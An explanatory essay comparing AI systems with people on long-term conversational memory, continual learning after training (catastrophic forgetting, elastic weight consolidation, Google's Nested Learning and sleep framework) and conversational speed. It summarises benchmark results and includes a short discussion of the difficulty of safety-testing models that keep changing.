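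Both tests are also fairly easy. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a result of 74% on LoCoMo from a system that only searched through files. Penfield Labs objects that the standard LongMemEval fits in a modern context window, so a system can pass without any long-term memory. The longer version does not have this problem. In *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), a model that read as much of the history as it could scored 50.6% on the standard version and 12.2% on the longer one, where it could see only 128,000 of the 1.5 million tokens. SeCom, a memory system, fell only from 56% to 42.8%.

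*Synthius-Mem* (2026) gives the human baseline on LoCoMo as 87.9 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Results for most recent systems instead give the share of answers that an AI judge accepts. F1 marks down a correct answer for extra words, so a system with 91% from an AI judge has not necessarily done better than people with an F1 of 87.9.

### BEAM and conversations of ten million tokens

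Tavakoli and colleagues built BEAM to be longer and harder. It has 100 synthetic conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens, each with a continuous storyline, and 2,000 questions that people checked. The questions cover ten abilities, including putting events in order, noticing contradictions and following an instruction given long ago. For most of them, an AI judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point that a good answer must contain. The results for Llama 4 Maverick, one of four models tested, show what length does:

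| Conversation length | Full history, or as much as fits | Simple search | LIGHT, the authors' memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 24.0% | 32.3% | 35.8% |
| 500,000 tokens | 28.3% | 33.0% | 35.9% |
| 1 million tokens | 25.9% | 30.7% | 33.6% |
| 10 million tokens | 10.4% | 24.9% | 26.6% |

LIGHT searches the old conversation, keeps the latest exchanges in the context window and maintains running notes. Its score fell by about a quarter as the conversation grew a hundredfold. The full-history method's score stayed fairly steady until the conversation no longer fit in the window, then fell sharply. No method scored above 6% at detecting contradictions, at any conversation length or with any of the four models.

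Scores have risen quickly since. In August, *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) reported 67.5% at one million tokens. In September, Wang reported that the systems OmniMemEval had tested at ten million tokens scored between 43% and 60%, about twice the best result of a year earlier. Some of the gain comes from better answering models and has little to do with memory. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) makes this point about its own score at 100,000 tokens, which beat the best published LIGHT result by 13.8 points after a switch to Gemini 3 Flash.

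Conversation length is becoming less of an obstacle. Wang's system cost only 11% more per question on conversations with 80 times as many records as the shortest ones, though its score fell from 64.5% to 51.2%.

### Facts that are no longer true

Uddin and colleagues designed a test called Memora to penalise answers that include an outdated fact alongside the right one. Most tests give such answers credit. They simulated ten people who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version has nearly 2,000 sessions per person and about 1,170 changes to what the assistant should know. Of these changes, 63% add a fact, 18% update one and 19% delete one. To answer the test questions, the assistant must recall something, reason from it (for example, to work out how much of a budget is left) or recommend something.

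The score is

max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

where P is the share of required current facts in the answer and F is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts checked. If an answer contains all four current facts but also one of two outdated ones, then P is 1, F is 0.5 and λ is 2/6, so the score is 0.83. This is quite a mild penalty for telling someone two incompatible things.

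Scores were still low. On the quarterly histories, the best scores out of 100 were 41 for recall, 53 for recommendations and 11 for reasoning. Memory systems led on recall and GPT-5.2 led on recommendations, probably because a plausible film suggestion can earn points even if the system has missed half the user's history. For the memory systems, the penalty for outdated facts grew from 18 points on weekly histories to almost 30 on quarterly ones, out of a possible 300 across the three tasks. They retrieved more obsolete material as they stored more. One user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary novels, but the system still recommended a historical biography.

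Uddin and colleagues examined 75 errors by hand. Outdated facts caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, and all 25 reasoning errors came from retrieving only some of the relevant facts. The six memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, already an old and weak model, so newer combinations of memory system and model would probably do better. The large models tested without a memory system were also at a disadvantage, because the longer histories didn't fit in their context windows.

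### Things nobody said outright

A good listener also remembers what a remark implies. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says they want to avoid distractions before an important exam and, much later, asks whether to start a new TV series. They haven't asked the assistant to recall anything, but a helpful answer depends on remembering the exam.

The researchers generated pairs like this, inserted them into LoCoMo's dialogues and removed any pair whose two halves looked too similar. An AI judge decided whether each answer was consistent with the earlier remark. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26%, compared with 72% on the original LoCoMo questions. Three memory systems running on GPT-4o scored 15–17%, below the 21% that GPT-4o scored with the full dialogue.

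The memory systems were at a disadvantage because they search by similarity, and the researchers had filtered similarity out. Gemini did not have this disadvantage, since the entire dialogue was in its context window, but it still failed to use the remark.

Models do better at this when the connection is more obvious. In one of Pakhomov and colleagues' categories, a user mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks for weekend ideas. The same Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about 66% of such cases after 300 conversations. Most people would see at once that a broken ankle rules out hiking, whereas the link between an exam and a TV series is a matter of judgment. People miss such links too, and Li and colleagues compare models only with one another, so 26% may be closer to a typical friend's score than it sounds.

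### Storing and using

AI systems passed people at storing conversations long ago. A person who spent five and a half hours reading somebody's chat history would struggle to answer detailed questions about it a month later, while the best systems now get more than 90% of them right. Comparing this result with how little people recall of their own chats is a little unfair, because the people in those studies had no specific questions to jog their memories. A fairer test would put LongMemEval's questions to people who had read the histories once and had no notes, though they would be very unlikely to outscore the best systems.

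Using stored information is a separate skill from storing it, and depends heavily on the model that answers. When Wang kept the stored records the same and replaced the small answering model with one that reasons before it replies, the LongMemEval score rose by 9.6 points. The score on questions about time rose from 77% to 93%. Better reasoning therefore seems able to largely solve the problem of ordering events, a well-known weakness in 2025, at least when the messages are dated and there are only a few to sort. The problem is harder when the same fact changes repeatedly. *EverMemBench* (2026) finds that a system must then track when each version was valid, and that finding similar passages is not enough.

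Relevance seems harder to fix. Searching by similarity works when the question resembles the answer, and *EverMemBench* identifies this reliance on resemblance as the bottleneck in knowing when a memory applies. Group conversations add to the difficulty because the system has to combine remarks from several people. A high recall score also doesn't guarantee sensible action. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores failed badly when they had to use their memories to make a series of decisions.

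One objection is that this isn't really a memory problem. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) criticises LoCoMo and LongMemEval for mixing memory with reasoning, and proposes tests that need as little reasoning as possible. Such tests would help engineers find faults, but to a user, an assistant has forgotten the exam if it has the exam on file and still recommends the TV series.

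### What assistants keep, and what they must forget

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all been able to draw on a user's earlier chats since 2025. They use external memory, which users can turn off. ChatGPT has a list of saved facts, which the user can read and delete one by one, and can also refer to past chats more generally. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so that details about one client do not appear in work for another. None of them is guaranteed to recall everything, and a user cannot easily tell whether a missing detail was never stored or was stored but not retrieved.

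Some of the forgetting is deliberate. All three offer temporary or incognito chats that are not saved to the assistant's memory, although the companies may keep a copy for a while. When these features came out, Google kept Gemini's temporary chats for up to 72 hours and OpenAI kept ChatGPT's for up to 30 days. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and in many circumstances gives people the right to have it erased. These rules also protect people who have never used the assistant but whose friends have told it about them.

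Deletion is harder than it looks because a memory system makes copies. The old address of the user who moved to Lisbon may be in the original message, an extracted fact, an embedding and a summary. Wang warns that deletion rules have to cover the index as well as the raw records. Summaries are the most awkward case because removing one fact may mean rewriting the whole set, as with LIGHT's notes, which the system repeatedly merges and compresses. Removing a fact that training had spread across a model's weights would be harder still, which gives developers another reason to keep personal memories outside the model.

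The law can also stop AI companies from deleting data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until September 2025.

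## Can AI systems keep learning after training?

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from experience after the main training has ended. It is different from keeping a record. Suppose a lawyer has an AI assistant draft her letters to clients. Over a year she makes two hundred corrections, such as making a letter to an old client less stiff or putting the good news before the fee. With external memory, the assistant can store them all and return any of them word for word, which no human trainee could do. But after the same corrections, a good trainee could write to a kind of client that none of them covered, and the lawyer would find little to change.

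A test of learning needs new cases that the corrections don't cover, because asking for an old correction tests only recall. Language models can often generalise from corrections in their context window, which researchers call in-context learning, but the effect lasts only as long as the corrections stay there. The model's weights are the same for the two-hundredth letter as for the first, so the assistant has to reread the corrections for every letter. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, compares such systems to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin instead. This gap also explains GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage.

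### How new training erases old knowledge

A model can keep learning if it is trained on its new experience, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when new training changes the weights that held it. A network with two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Training shifts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the squared error on the current task.

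1. Task A is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Starting from zero, training raises w₁ to 1. The second input is 0, so w₂ makes no difference and stays at 0.
2. Task B is to output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 1. The network outputs 1 + 0 = 1, which is too high.
3. Lowering either weight would reduce the error equally fast, so training lowers both by the same amount, to 0.5 and −0.5. The network now outputs 0, as task B requires.
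4. On task A, the network now outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

The examples of task B contain no information about task A, so training on them did not penalize changing w₁. The damage was avoidable, because weights of 1 and −1 solve both tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that large networks probably have such solutions too. Many settings of the weights perform a task equally well, so one that also suits the new task is likely to lie close to the old setting, though plain training finds it only by luck.

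In a language model, each weight contributes to many facts and skills, so training on one lawyer's letters could make the model worse at something unrelated. Making the model bigger may not help. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the two-weight network practises tasks A and B in turn, its weights settle at 1 and −1. But somebody has to keep the old examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount to store and replay grows in proportion. For a personal assistant, replay would also mean retraining on years of private conversation, some of which the user may have asked the company to delete.

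Some forms of replay need no stored examples. Maxim Bazhenov and colleagues gave artificial networks a kind of sleep (UC San Diego, 2022). During this sleep, the networks received only noise as input, while a simple rule adjusted each connection according to the activity at its two ends. Earlier patterns reappeared spontaneously, and the networks recovered tasks they had forgotten.

Elastic weight consolidation, the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, protects the weights that mattered most to the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

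L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)²

where L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᴬᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how sharply performance on task A would suffer if that weight changed. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer.

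In the two-weight network, F is positive for w₁ and zero for w₂, because w₂ had no effect on task A. Training therefore leaves w₁ at 1, moves w₂ to −1 and solves both tasks. If the springs were equally stiff, with F = 1 for both weights and λ = 4, training would stop at 0.75 and −0.25. The network would then output 0.75 on task A and 0.5 on task B, which are both wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way for each new task. With plain training, the network lost its ability to do the earlier tasks. Equal penalties on changing each weight left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

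In a harder experiment, a single network alternated between ten Atari games. It could score at most one point per game, awarded for playing at human level. With plain training, its total stayed below one point because it forgot each game while learning the next. With the penalty, it learned several games, though it also had a few weights reserved for each game and a component that identified which game it was playing.

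These tasks are tiny compared with what a language model knows. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks (2021)* adds that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that the penalty may not suit longer sequences. The penalty also adds no capacity to the network, so fewer weights remain free to change as tasks accumulate.

Companies often avoid the problem by freezing the model and training a small set of extra weights on top, a method called low-rank adaptation. Because the original weights do not change, removing the extra ones restores the old model. This works well for small adjustments, but Transformer suggests it cannot adapt a model to a very different subject, just as sticky notes cannot turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

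### Nested Learning and Hope

In November 2025, Google researchers proposed designing the network itself to keep learning. In an ordinary language model, the attention mechanism adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the context is gone, while the weights stay fixed. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) fills the gap between these extremes with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every thousand tokens and the next every ten thousand. Each block adds up the corrections it receives and applies them all at the end of its interval. The fast blocks pick up new material quickly, while the slow ones retain older knowledge, some of which can return to a fast block that has lost it.

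Hope, the model they built on this principle, combines the chain with a module that adjusts how it learns as it reads. For some tests, they kept ordinary attention, converted existing Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models sorted short texts into categories that were introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. On all three datasets, the converted models beat both elastic weight consolidation and an unconverted Llama with the same extra training.

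One test measured how well models could translate into English from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not been trained on, after being given material in each. When the models had to learn only one language, Hope did as well as in-context learning or better. When they had to learn both in sequence, in-context learning fell almost to the level of a model given no material, while Hope with three additional memory levels nearly matched the results of in-context learning on each language separately.

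Behrouz and colleagues also trained the full Hope design from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common-sense reasoning, compared with 53.4% for a standard model of the same size. But the standard model scored higher on all six tests of recalling information from a short text, once by 67.3 to 41.9. Hope compresses what it reads, whereas standard attention keeps every token. A system that learned only by compression would probably be worse than today's assistants at quoting last month's conversation, so it would still need to keep records of what was said.

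In Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote of mitigating or "even completely" avoiding catastrophic forgetting. The paper is more careful and concludes that the problem is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to forget something to make room. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that the idea was not new and that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. He also said people still have to feed such models neatly packaged data. A human learner collects experience, works out what the problem is and decides what is worth keeping.

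### The sleep framework

Google's next proposal, a sleep framework, lets the model add capacity. Google announced it in October 2026, although an early version of the research had been public since September 2025. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same chain of fast and slow blocks. When a fast block is due to change, the model stops taking input and goes through two stages.

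The first stage is consolidation. The system calculates the change to the fast block but does not apply it yet. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block and trains only those, on text that the old version generates, until the model with the planned change responds much as it did before. Then it makes the change and clears any temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block. The slow block's older weights stay frozen throughout, which protects what they have stored. Growth is limited in practice because the simplest implementation builds in spare weights at the start and switches them on as needed.

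In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new material, and the system trains copies of the model on the most promising ones. The system rewards a text if the copy trained on it does better on a test, so the model gradually learns to write useful study material. Random parts of the model also contribute to the texts, which is meant to connect new knowledge with old.

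One experiment tested whether models could learn facts from passages and later answer questions about them without seeing the passages. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
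| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep with four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Training on the passages alone brought almost no improvement. Most of the gain came from rewriting them as study material, which SEAL already did in 2025, so sleep added only two or three points. Even with the best method, the model got more than half the questions wrong. The answers were all in the passages, so the task would be much easier for a model with the right passage in its context window.

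In another test, a model with one billion weights solved 80% of a set of eight abstract puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, a difference of less than one puzzle. Behrouz and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Manchu and Kalamang and found that more rounds of consolidation reduced forgetting. With ordinary additional training, the model lost at least one of the two languages. None of these experiments tested a model over months of use or measured whether it improved from one person's corrections. The largest models had eight billion weights.

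### Did 2026 bring a satisfying solution?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas, quoted by Transformer, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method he helped to develop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

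With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong. The word "satisfying" is vague, but no leading company appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from conversations with users. Google had good reason to emphasize progress when it announced its new method on 27 October, yet Google Research's *The sleep framework* still describes language models as "largely static" after release.

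Progress has been real but narrow:

- Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses one language model to write news stories and questions about recent events, then trains another on them. Inc. Russia reported in November that a Gemma 3 model trained this way answered 79% of questions about invented future events correctly, compared with 54% for a leading alternative. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, where looking them up in a database still worked better.
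- In a study from the University of Illinois and five other universities, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), every session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves.
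- Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. It cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Here the job stays the same and only the product changes, which is far simpler than learning whatever a user happens to teach.

Patel made a milder forecast for 2026 in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He expected a lab to release something it would call continual learning, which would be progress but not a solution. The sleep framework fits that description if a research method counts as a release. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, until about 2030 to 2035, so even this prominent sceptic expects a solution long before 2050.

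### Would better notes be enough?

Some researchers think a model's weights don't need to change after training. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has argued that companies only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. An assistant could write notes at the end of each day on what it had learned. At 1,000 tokens a day, the notes would take about sixteen months to fill half of a million-token context window. By then the company would probably have released a better model, which could condense the notes and make better use of them. The company could also train the next model on lessons that apply to all users. Users would then see the assistant improve with experience, even though each model's weights stayed fixed after training.

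Patel replies that much of what makes workers valuable is never written down. He describes a biologist whose job includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel agrees but argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small judgments, so building a training programme for each would not be worth the cost. A person can learn to make them from a few remarks and some practice.

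Notes seem likely to be enough for most of what a personal assistant needs to learn about its user. People can state many of their preferences in a sentence, and a model that reasons well can extend them to new cases. Notes are less promising for perception and for skills where the expert can't explain the rule. The two-language experiment is evidence that in-context learning has limits even for material that fits in the prompt, though it used small models. Notes also help only if the system retrieves the right one, and memory systems still do badly when a remark matters for reasons nobody stated.

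If AI systems become able to keep learning in their weights, they could overcome a human limit that notes do little to overcome. People cannot copy a skill from one head to another. Patel describes a possible future in which many copies of a model do different jobs and pass what they learn back to a central version. He expects diminishing returns eventually. Each of the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal on the job, but he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that all the others had missed. Still, a new copy could start with more experience than any person could gain in a career.

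### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety testing depends on people using the same model that the testers examined. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI rely on a single static model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi similarly said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after its release. Transformer notes that if models updated on all feedback, malicious users could also easily teach them to be racist, and well-meaning users might make them forget their original training.

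Scheduled learning would ease the problem. A company could let a model change only during sleep, test the result before anyone used it and go back to the old version if it failed. This is manageable for one shared model but much harder if millions of users each have their own. The Illinois researchers want a person to approve every model that edits itself, which would be impractical at that scale. Notes are easier to correct because a user can read them and delete a bad one, whereas nobody can reliably find the source of a bad habit among billions of weights.

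Employers do not retest people daily, even though people also change with experience, but people usually change slowly. A bad lesson also affects one employee at a time, while a shared model could pass it to every user overnight. Commercial pressure might also shorten the testing. Patel argued in August 2026 that if models learned mainly from use, a lab that held back its best model for four months would lose four months of experience to its competitors.

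Amodei suggested in February 2026 that continual learning might not be necessary, and that doing without it could be one way to keep AI systems safe. Companies may therefore keep their assistants' weights fixed even after they know how to let the assistants keep learning.

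## Are AI systems faster than people in conversation?

In conversation, a system's latency, the wait before its reply, matters more than its throughput. When a model reasons before it answers, it spends most of that wait writing out its reasoning token by token. If it writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning at 60 tokens per second, the user waits 50 seconds, however quickly the model read the question.

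### Reading and writing text

An adult reads about 5 tokens per second, speaks 3 to 4, and types about 1. In early November 2026, most of the top models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, an independent comparison of more than 250 models, generated 50 to 100 tokens per second. The fastest model on the leaderboard, Celeris-1, generated 1,581.

The leaderboard has no column for reading speed, but a minimum is easy to work out. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the default test until that month used a prompt of 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, with reasoning switched off, began its answer after 0.99 seconds. It therefore read at least 10,000 tokens per second, even counting the time the data spent on the network. That is about 7,500 words, or half an hour's reading for an adult. (Since 3 November the firm has included the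 initial wait in its writing speeds, so newer figures look lower and are not comparable.)

Specialised hardware can make a model write about ten times faster. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation. Cerebras and Groq chips reduce this delay by holding the weights in fast memory on the chip. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol reached up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 14 times its standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reported up to eight times the standard speed for a newer model in October. Both figures are suppliers' maximums. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives 3,431 tokens per second for a rack of Groq chips running Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model. However, that test served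 one request at a time, while the next-fastest service, at 870 tokens per second, was serving many customers at once.

An AI system can generate text quickly and still take several seconds to answer. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* describes a service that ran Kimi K2.6 at close to 1,000 tokens per second but took 5.6 seconds to complete a 500-token reply. Writing 500 tokens at that speed takes about half a second, so the model probably spent most of the remaining time on reasoning.

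### Summarising a 300-page book

Suppose a person and a model each read a 300-page book and write a 750-word summary. At 300 words a page, the book has 90,000 words, or 120,000 tokens.

- An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs 6 hours and 15 minutes for the book. Typing the summary at 51 words a minute takes another 15 minutes, with no pauses for thought.
- GPT-6.1 Terra without reasoning needs about 12 seconds to read and 12 to write, so it is roughly 1,000 times as fast.
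- Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort took more than ten minutes to start answering the standard prompt. If it reasoned for as long about the book, it would finish in about 11 minutes, 36 times as fast as the person.

These estimates assume that a model reads long texts at the same speed as short ones. It probably slows down somewhat on long texts, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, but even if this added a minute, the person would still take hours longer. However, the person will still remember part of the book a week later.

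### The usual chain for speech

Most voice assistants have passed a conversation through four separate programs. The delays below are typical for commercial services when the model does not reason before replying.

| Step | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the end of the turn | A detector waits for a set length of silence | About 0.5 s |
| Transcribe | A speech recogniser turns the last words into text | 0.1–0.3 s |
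| Generate | The language model reads the conversation and starts its reply | 0.5–1 s |
| Synthesise | A speech model turns the first words into sound | 0.1–0.2 s |
| Total | | 1.2–2 s |

People leave a gap of about 0.2 seconds between turns in conversation. Sweezy (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, compares the delays of this kind of system to those of a walkie-talkie. These delays used to be longer. In 2024 OpenAI reported average delays of 2.8 seconds for its voice mode with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

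The first step, detecting when the speaker has finished, causes the most trouble. A simple detector can't distinguish half a second of silence at the end of a turn from the same pause by someone trying to remember the rest of a phone number. Waiting for a longer silence reduces interruptions but slows every reply. People avoid this tradeoff by predicting the end of a turn from its grammar, meaning and melody, and engineers have started to do something similar. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a module that decides whether to reply based on what the user intends. A chained system built around it answered after 0.625 seconds on average, of which the module took 0.160 seconds.

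### Listening while speaking

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. In each short slice of time, it takes in a new piece of the user's speech and puts out a piece of its own, which may be silence. It doesn't need a separate program to detect the end of the user's turn, because it can start talking in any slice. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses slices of 80 milliseconds and can reply in about 200 milliseconds.

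OpenAI brought the approach to ChatGPT in July 2026 with GPT-Live. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, the model selects several times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can also say "mhmm" while the user talks. In OpenAI's test, people preferred it to ChatGPT's older voice mode in 75.7% of comparisons after conversations of five to ten minutes (Republic World's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live*). This result doesn't show how GPT-Live compares with a person. In September, OpenAI made the model available to other developers, with support for telephone calls (OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

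### Pauses, interruptions and overlapping speech

Many of the 2026 papers use Full-Duplex-Bench, a test that Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues released in 2025. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes how it works. The first version has 353 recordings in which the user pauses without finishing, 119 in which the user finishes, 200 in which the user interrupts, and 55 that call for a backchannel, a short signal such as "mm-hm" that doesn't claim the turn. The main measure is how often the model takes the turn, which it should do only when the user has finished or interrupted. With 55 backchannel recordings, one mistake changes the backchannel score by almost two percentage points.

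The original results show why delay alone is a poor measure. Moshi replied about a quarter of a second after a finished turn, close to human timing, but it also started talking during about 98% of the pauses. Google's Gemini Live did so during only about 30% of them, but took 1.3 seconds to reply. Systems have since improved at both. *HiThink Turn* reports an overall score of 0.933 out of 1, the highest among the systems it compares.

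A later version of the test covers four kinds of overlapping speech. While the model is talking, the user may interrupt, the user may say "mm-hm", someone else may speak to the user, or people may talk in the background. The model should stop only when the user interrupts. *M3-DuplexBench*, a newer test, therefore gives higher scores to models that stop quickly when interrupted and keep talking through a backchannel such as "mm-hm".

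Reported delays can make a system look better than it is. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that Full-Duplex-Bench records a delay of zero whenever the model makes a sound before the user has finished, so an early "mm-hm" can count as an instant reply. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) defines response latency as the time from the end of the user's turn to the start of the model's response. This measure also does not count waiting in a system's favor when a person would wait.

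*M3-DuplexBench* (2026) deals with this by comparing each of a system's delays with the one a person left at the same point. Suppose people answer an easy question immediately and a hard one after 0.8 seconds. A system that waits 0.4 seconds each time has the same average delay but is off by 0.4 seconds on both questions. The right response also depends on the situation. A caller reading out a card number wants silence, while a friend telling a story may want a murmur now and then. *DuplexGen* (2026) warns that models trained only on recordings of people may learn general timing but not what a particular situation calls for.

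AI systems are still slow to notice when the other person finishes a turn or interrupts. *TurnBench* (2026) tests 14 systems against events that people marked in recorded conversations. The strongest, which predicts upcoming speech from the sound, found 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. A person would typically have started replying more than a tenth of a second earlier. The system found 94.5% of interruptions but took almost a second. Scores for people on the same tests are scarce, so most comparisons have to rely on the average gap between turns in human conversation.

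### Thinking longer or answering on time

The delay caused by reasoning is clearest when the same model runs at different settings. These are Artificial Analysis's figures for GPT-6.1 Terra in early November. The score combines results from difficult tests of office work, programming and science, and the firm measured the waits using its standard prompts.

| Reasoning setting | Score | Wait before the answer |
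|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 1.0 s |
| Low | 29 | 1.5 s |
| Medium | 38 | 4.1 s |
| High | 42 | 21 s |
| Extra high | 45 | 68 s |
| Maximum | 51 | 289 s |

Few people would stay on the phone through a silence of nearly five minutes, which is how long Terra took at its maximum setting. Better models can score as well in less time. GPT-6 Astra at its medium setting scored 52, slightly more than Terra, after 8 seconds, a thirty-sixth of the time. Most conversation is also much easier than these tests.

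A voice system can reply quickly and still reason well by dividing the work between two models. GPT-Live sends hard questions to a slower model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps talking while it waits. The Decoder reports that this raised ChatGPT's voice score from 45.3% to 84.2% on GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, and from 0.7% to 75.2% on BrowseComp, which requires searching the web. People also gain time with fillers such as "let me see", but these cover a few seconds at most. A drawback of dividing the work is that the talking model may say something that the slower one then contradicts.

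Another method has the model reason while its own speech is playing. Ten seconds of speech takes about 36 tokens, and a model that writes 85 tokens per second produces 850 in that time, so it could use more than 800 to work out what to say next. In 2025, Cheng-Han Chiang and colleagues built Stitch, which does this by alternating short stretches of reasoning with stretches of speech.

A model can also start responding before the user has finished speaking, as people do. *HiThink Turn* describes a test in which the system could act as soon as an interrupting user's intention was clear, without waiting for the whole sentence. The share of successful responses rose from 89% to 98%, and the average time to a decision fell from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds.

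Faster chips shorten the wait for a reply. GPT-5.6 Sol takes about a minute and a half to produce 5,000 tokens of reasoning at its standard speed, compared with 7 seconds on Cerebras hardware. A 7-second wait is tolerable after a hard question, but it's still more than thirty times the usual gap between speakers in human conversation.

### Is AI only fast with text?

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) described GPT-5 as superhumanly fast in text and mathematics but lagging where a task needed perception or tools. GPT-5 also sometimes lost time by reasoning at length about simple tasks.

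The claim about text is right for throughput but overstates AI's advantage in latency. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed a wait of 198 seconds for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, and most people can answer a simple message sooner. The shortest wait in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in early December was 0.22 seconds, for Tiny Aya Global, but that model's context window holds only about 8,000 tokens, so it could not have taken the firm's longer tests. The next shortest wait was 0.64 seconds.

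AI systems that use tools have gained on people in speed since 2025, but it's hard to tell by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also advertises that Astra can do many time-consuming chores "faster than you can", but it bases this on the model's times in demonstrations and gives no times for people. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the number of actions doesn't show how long the model took.

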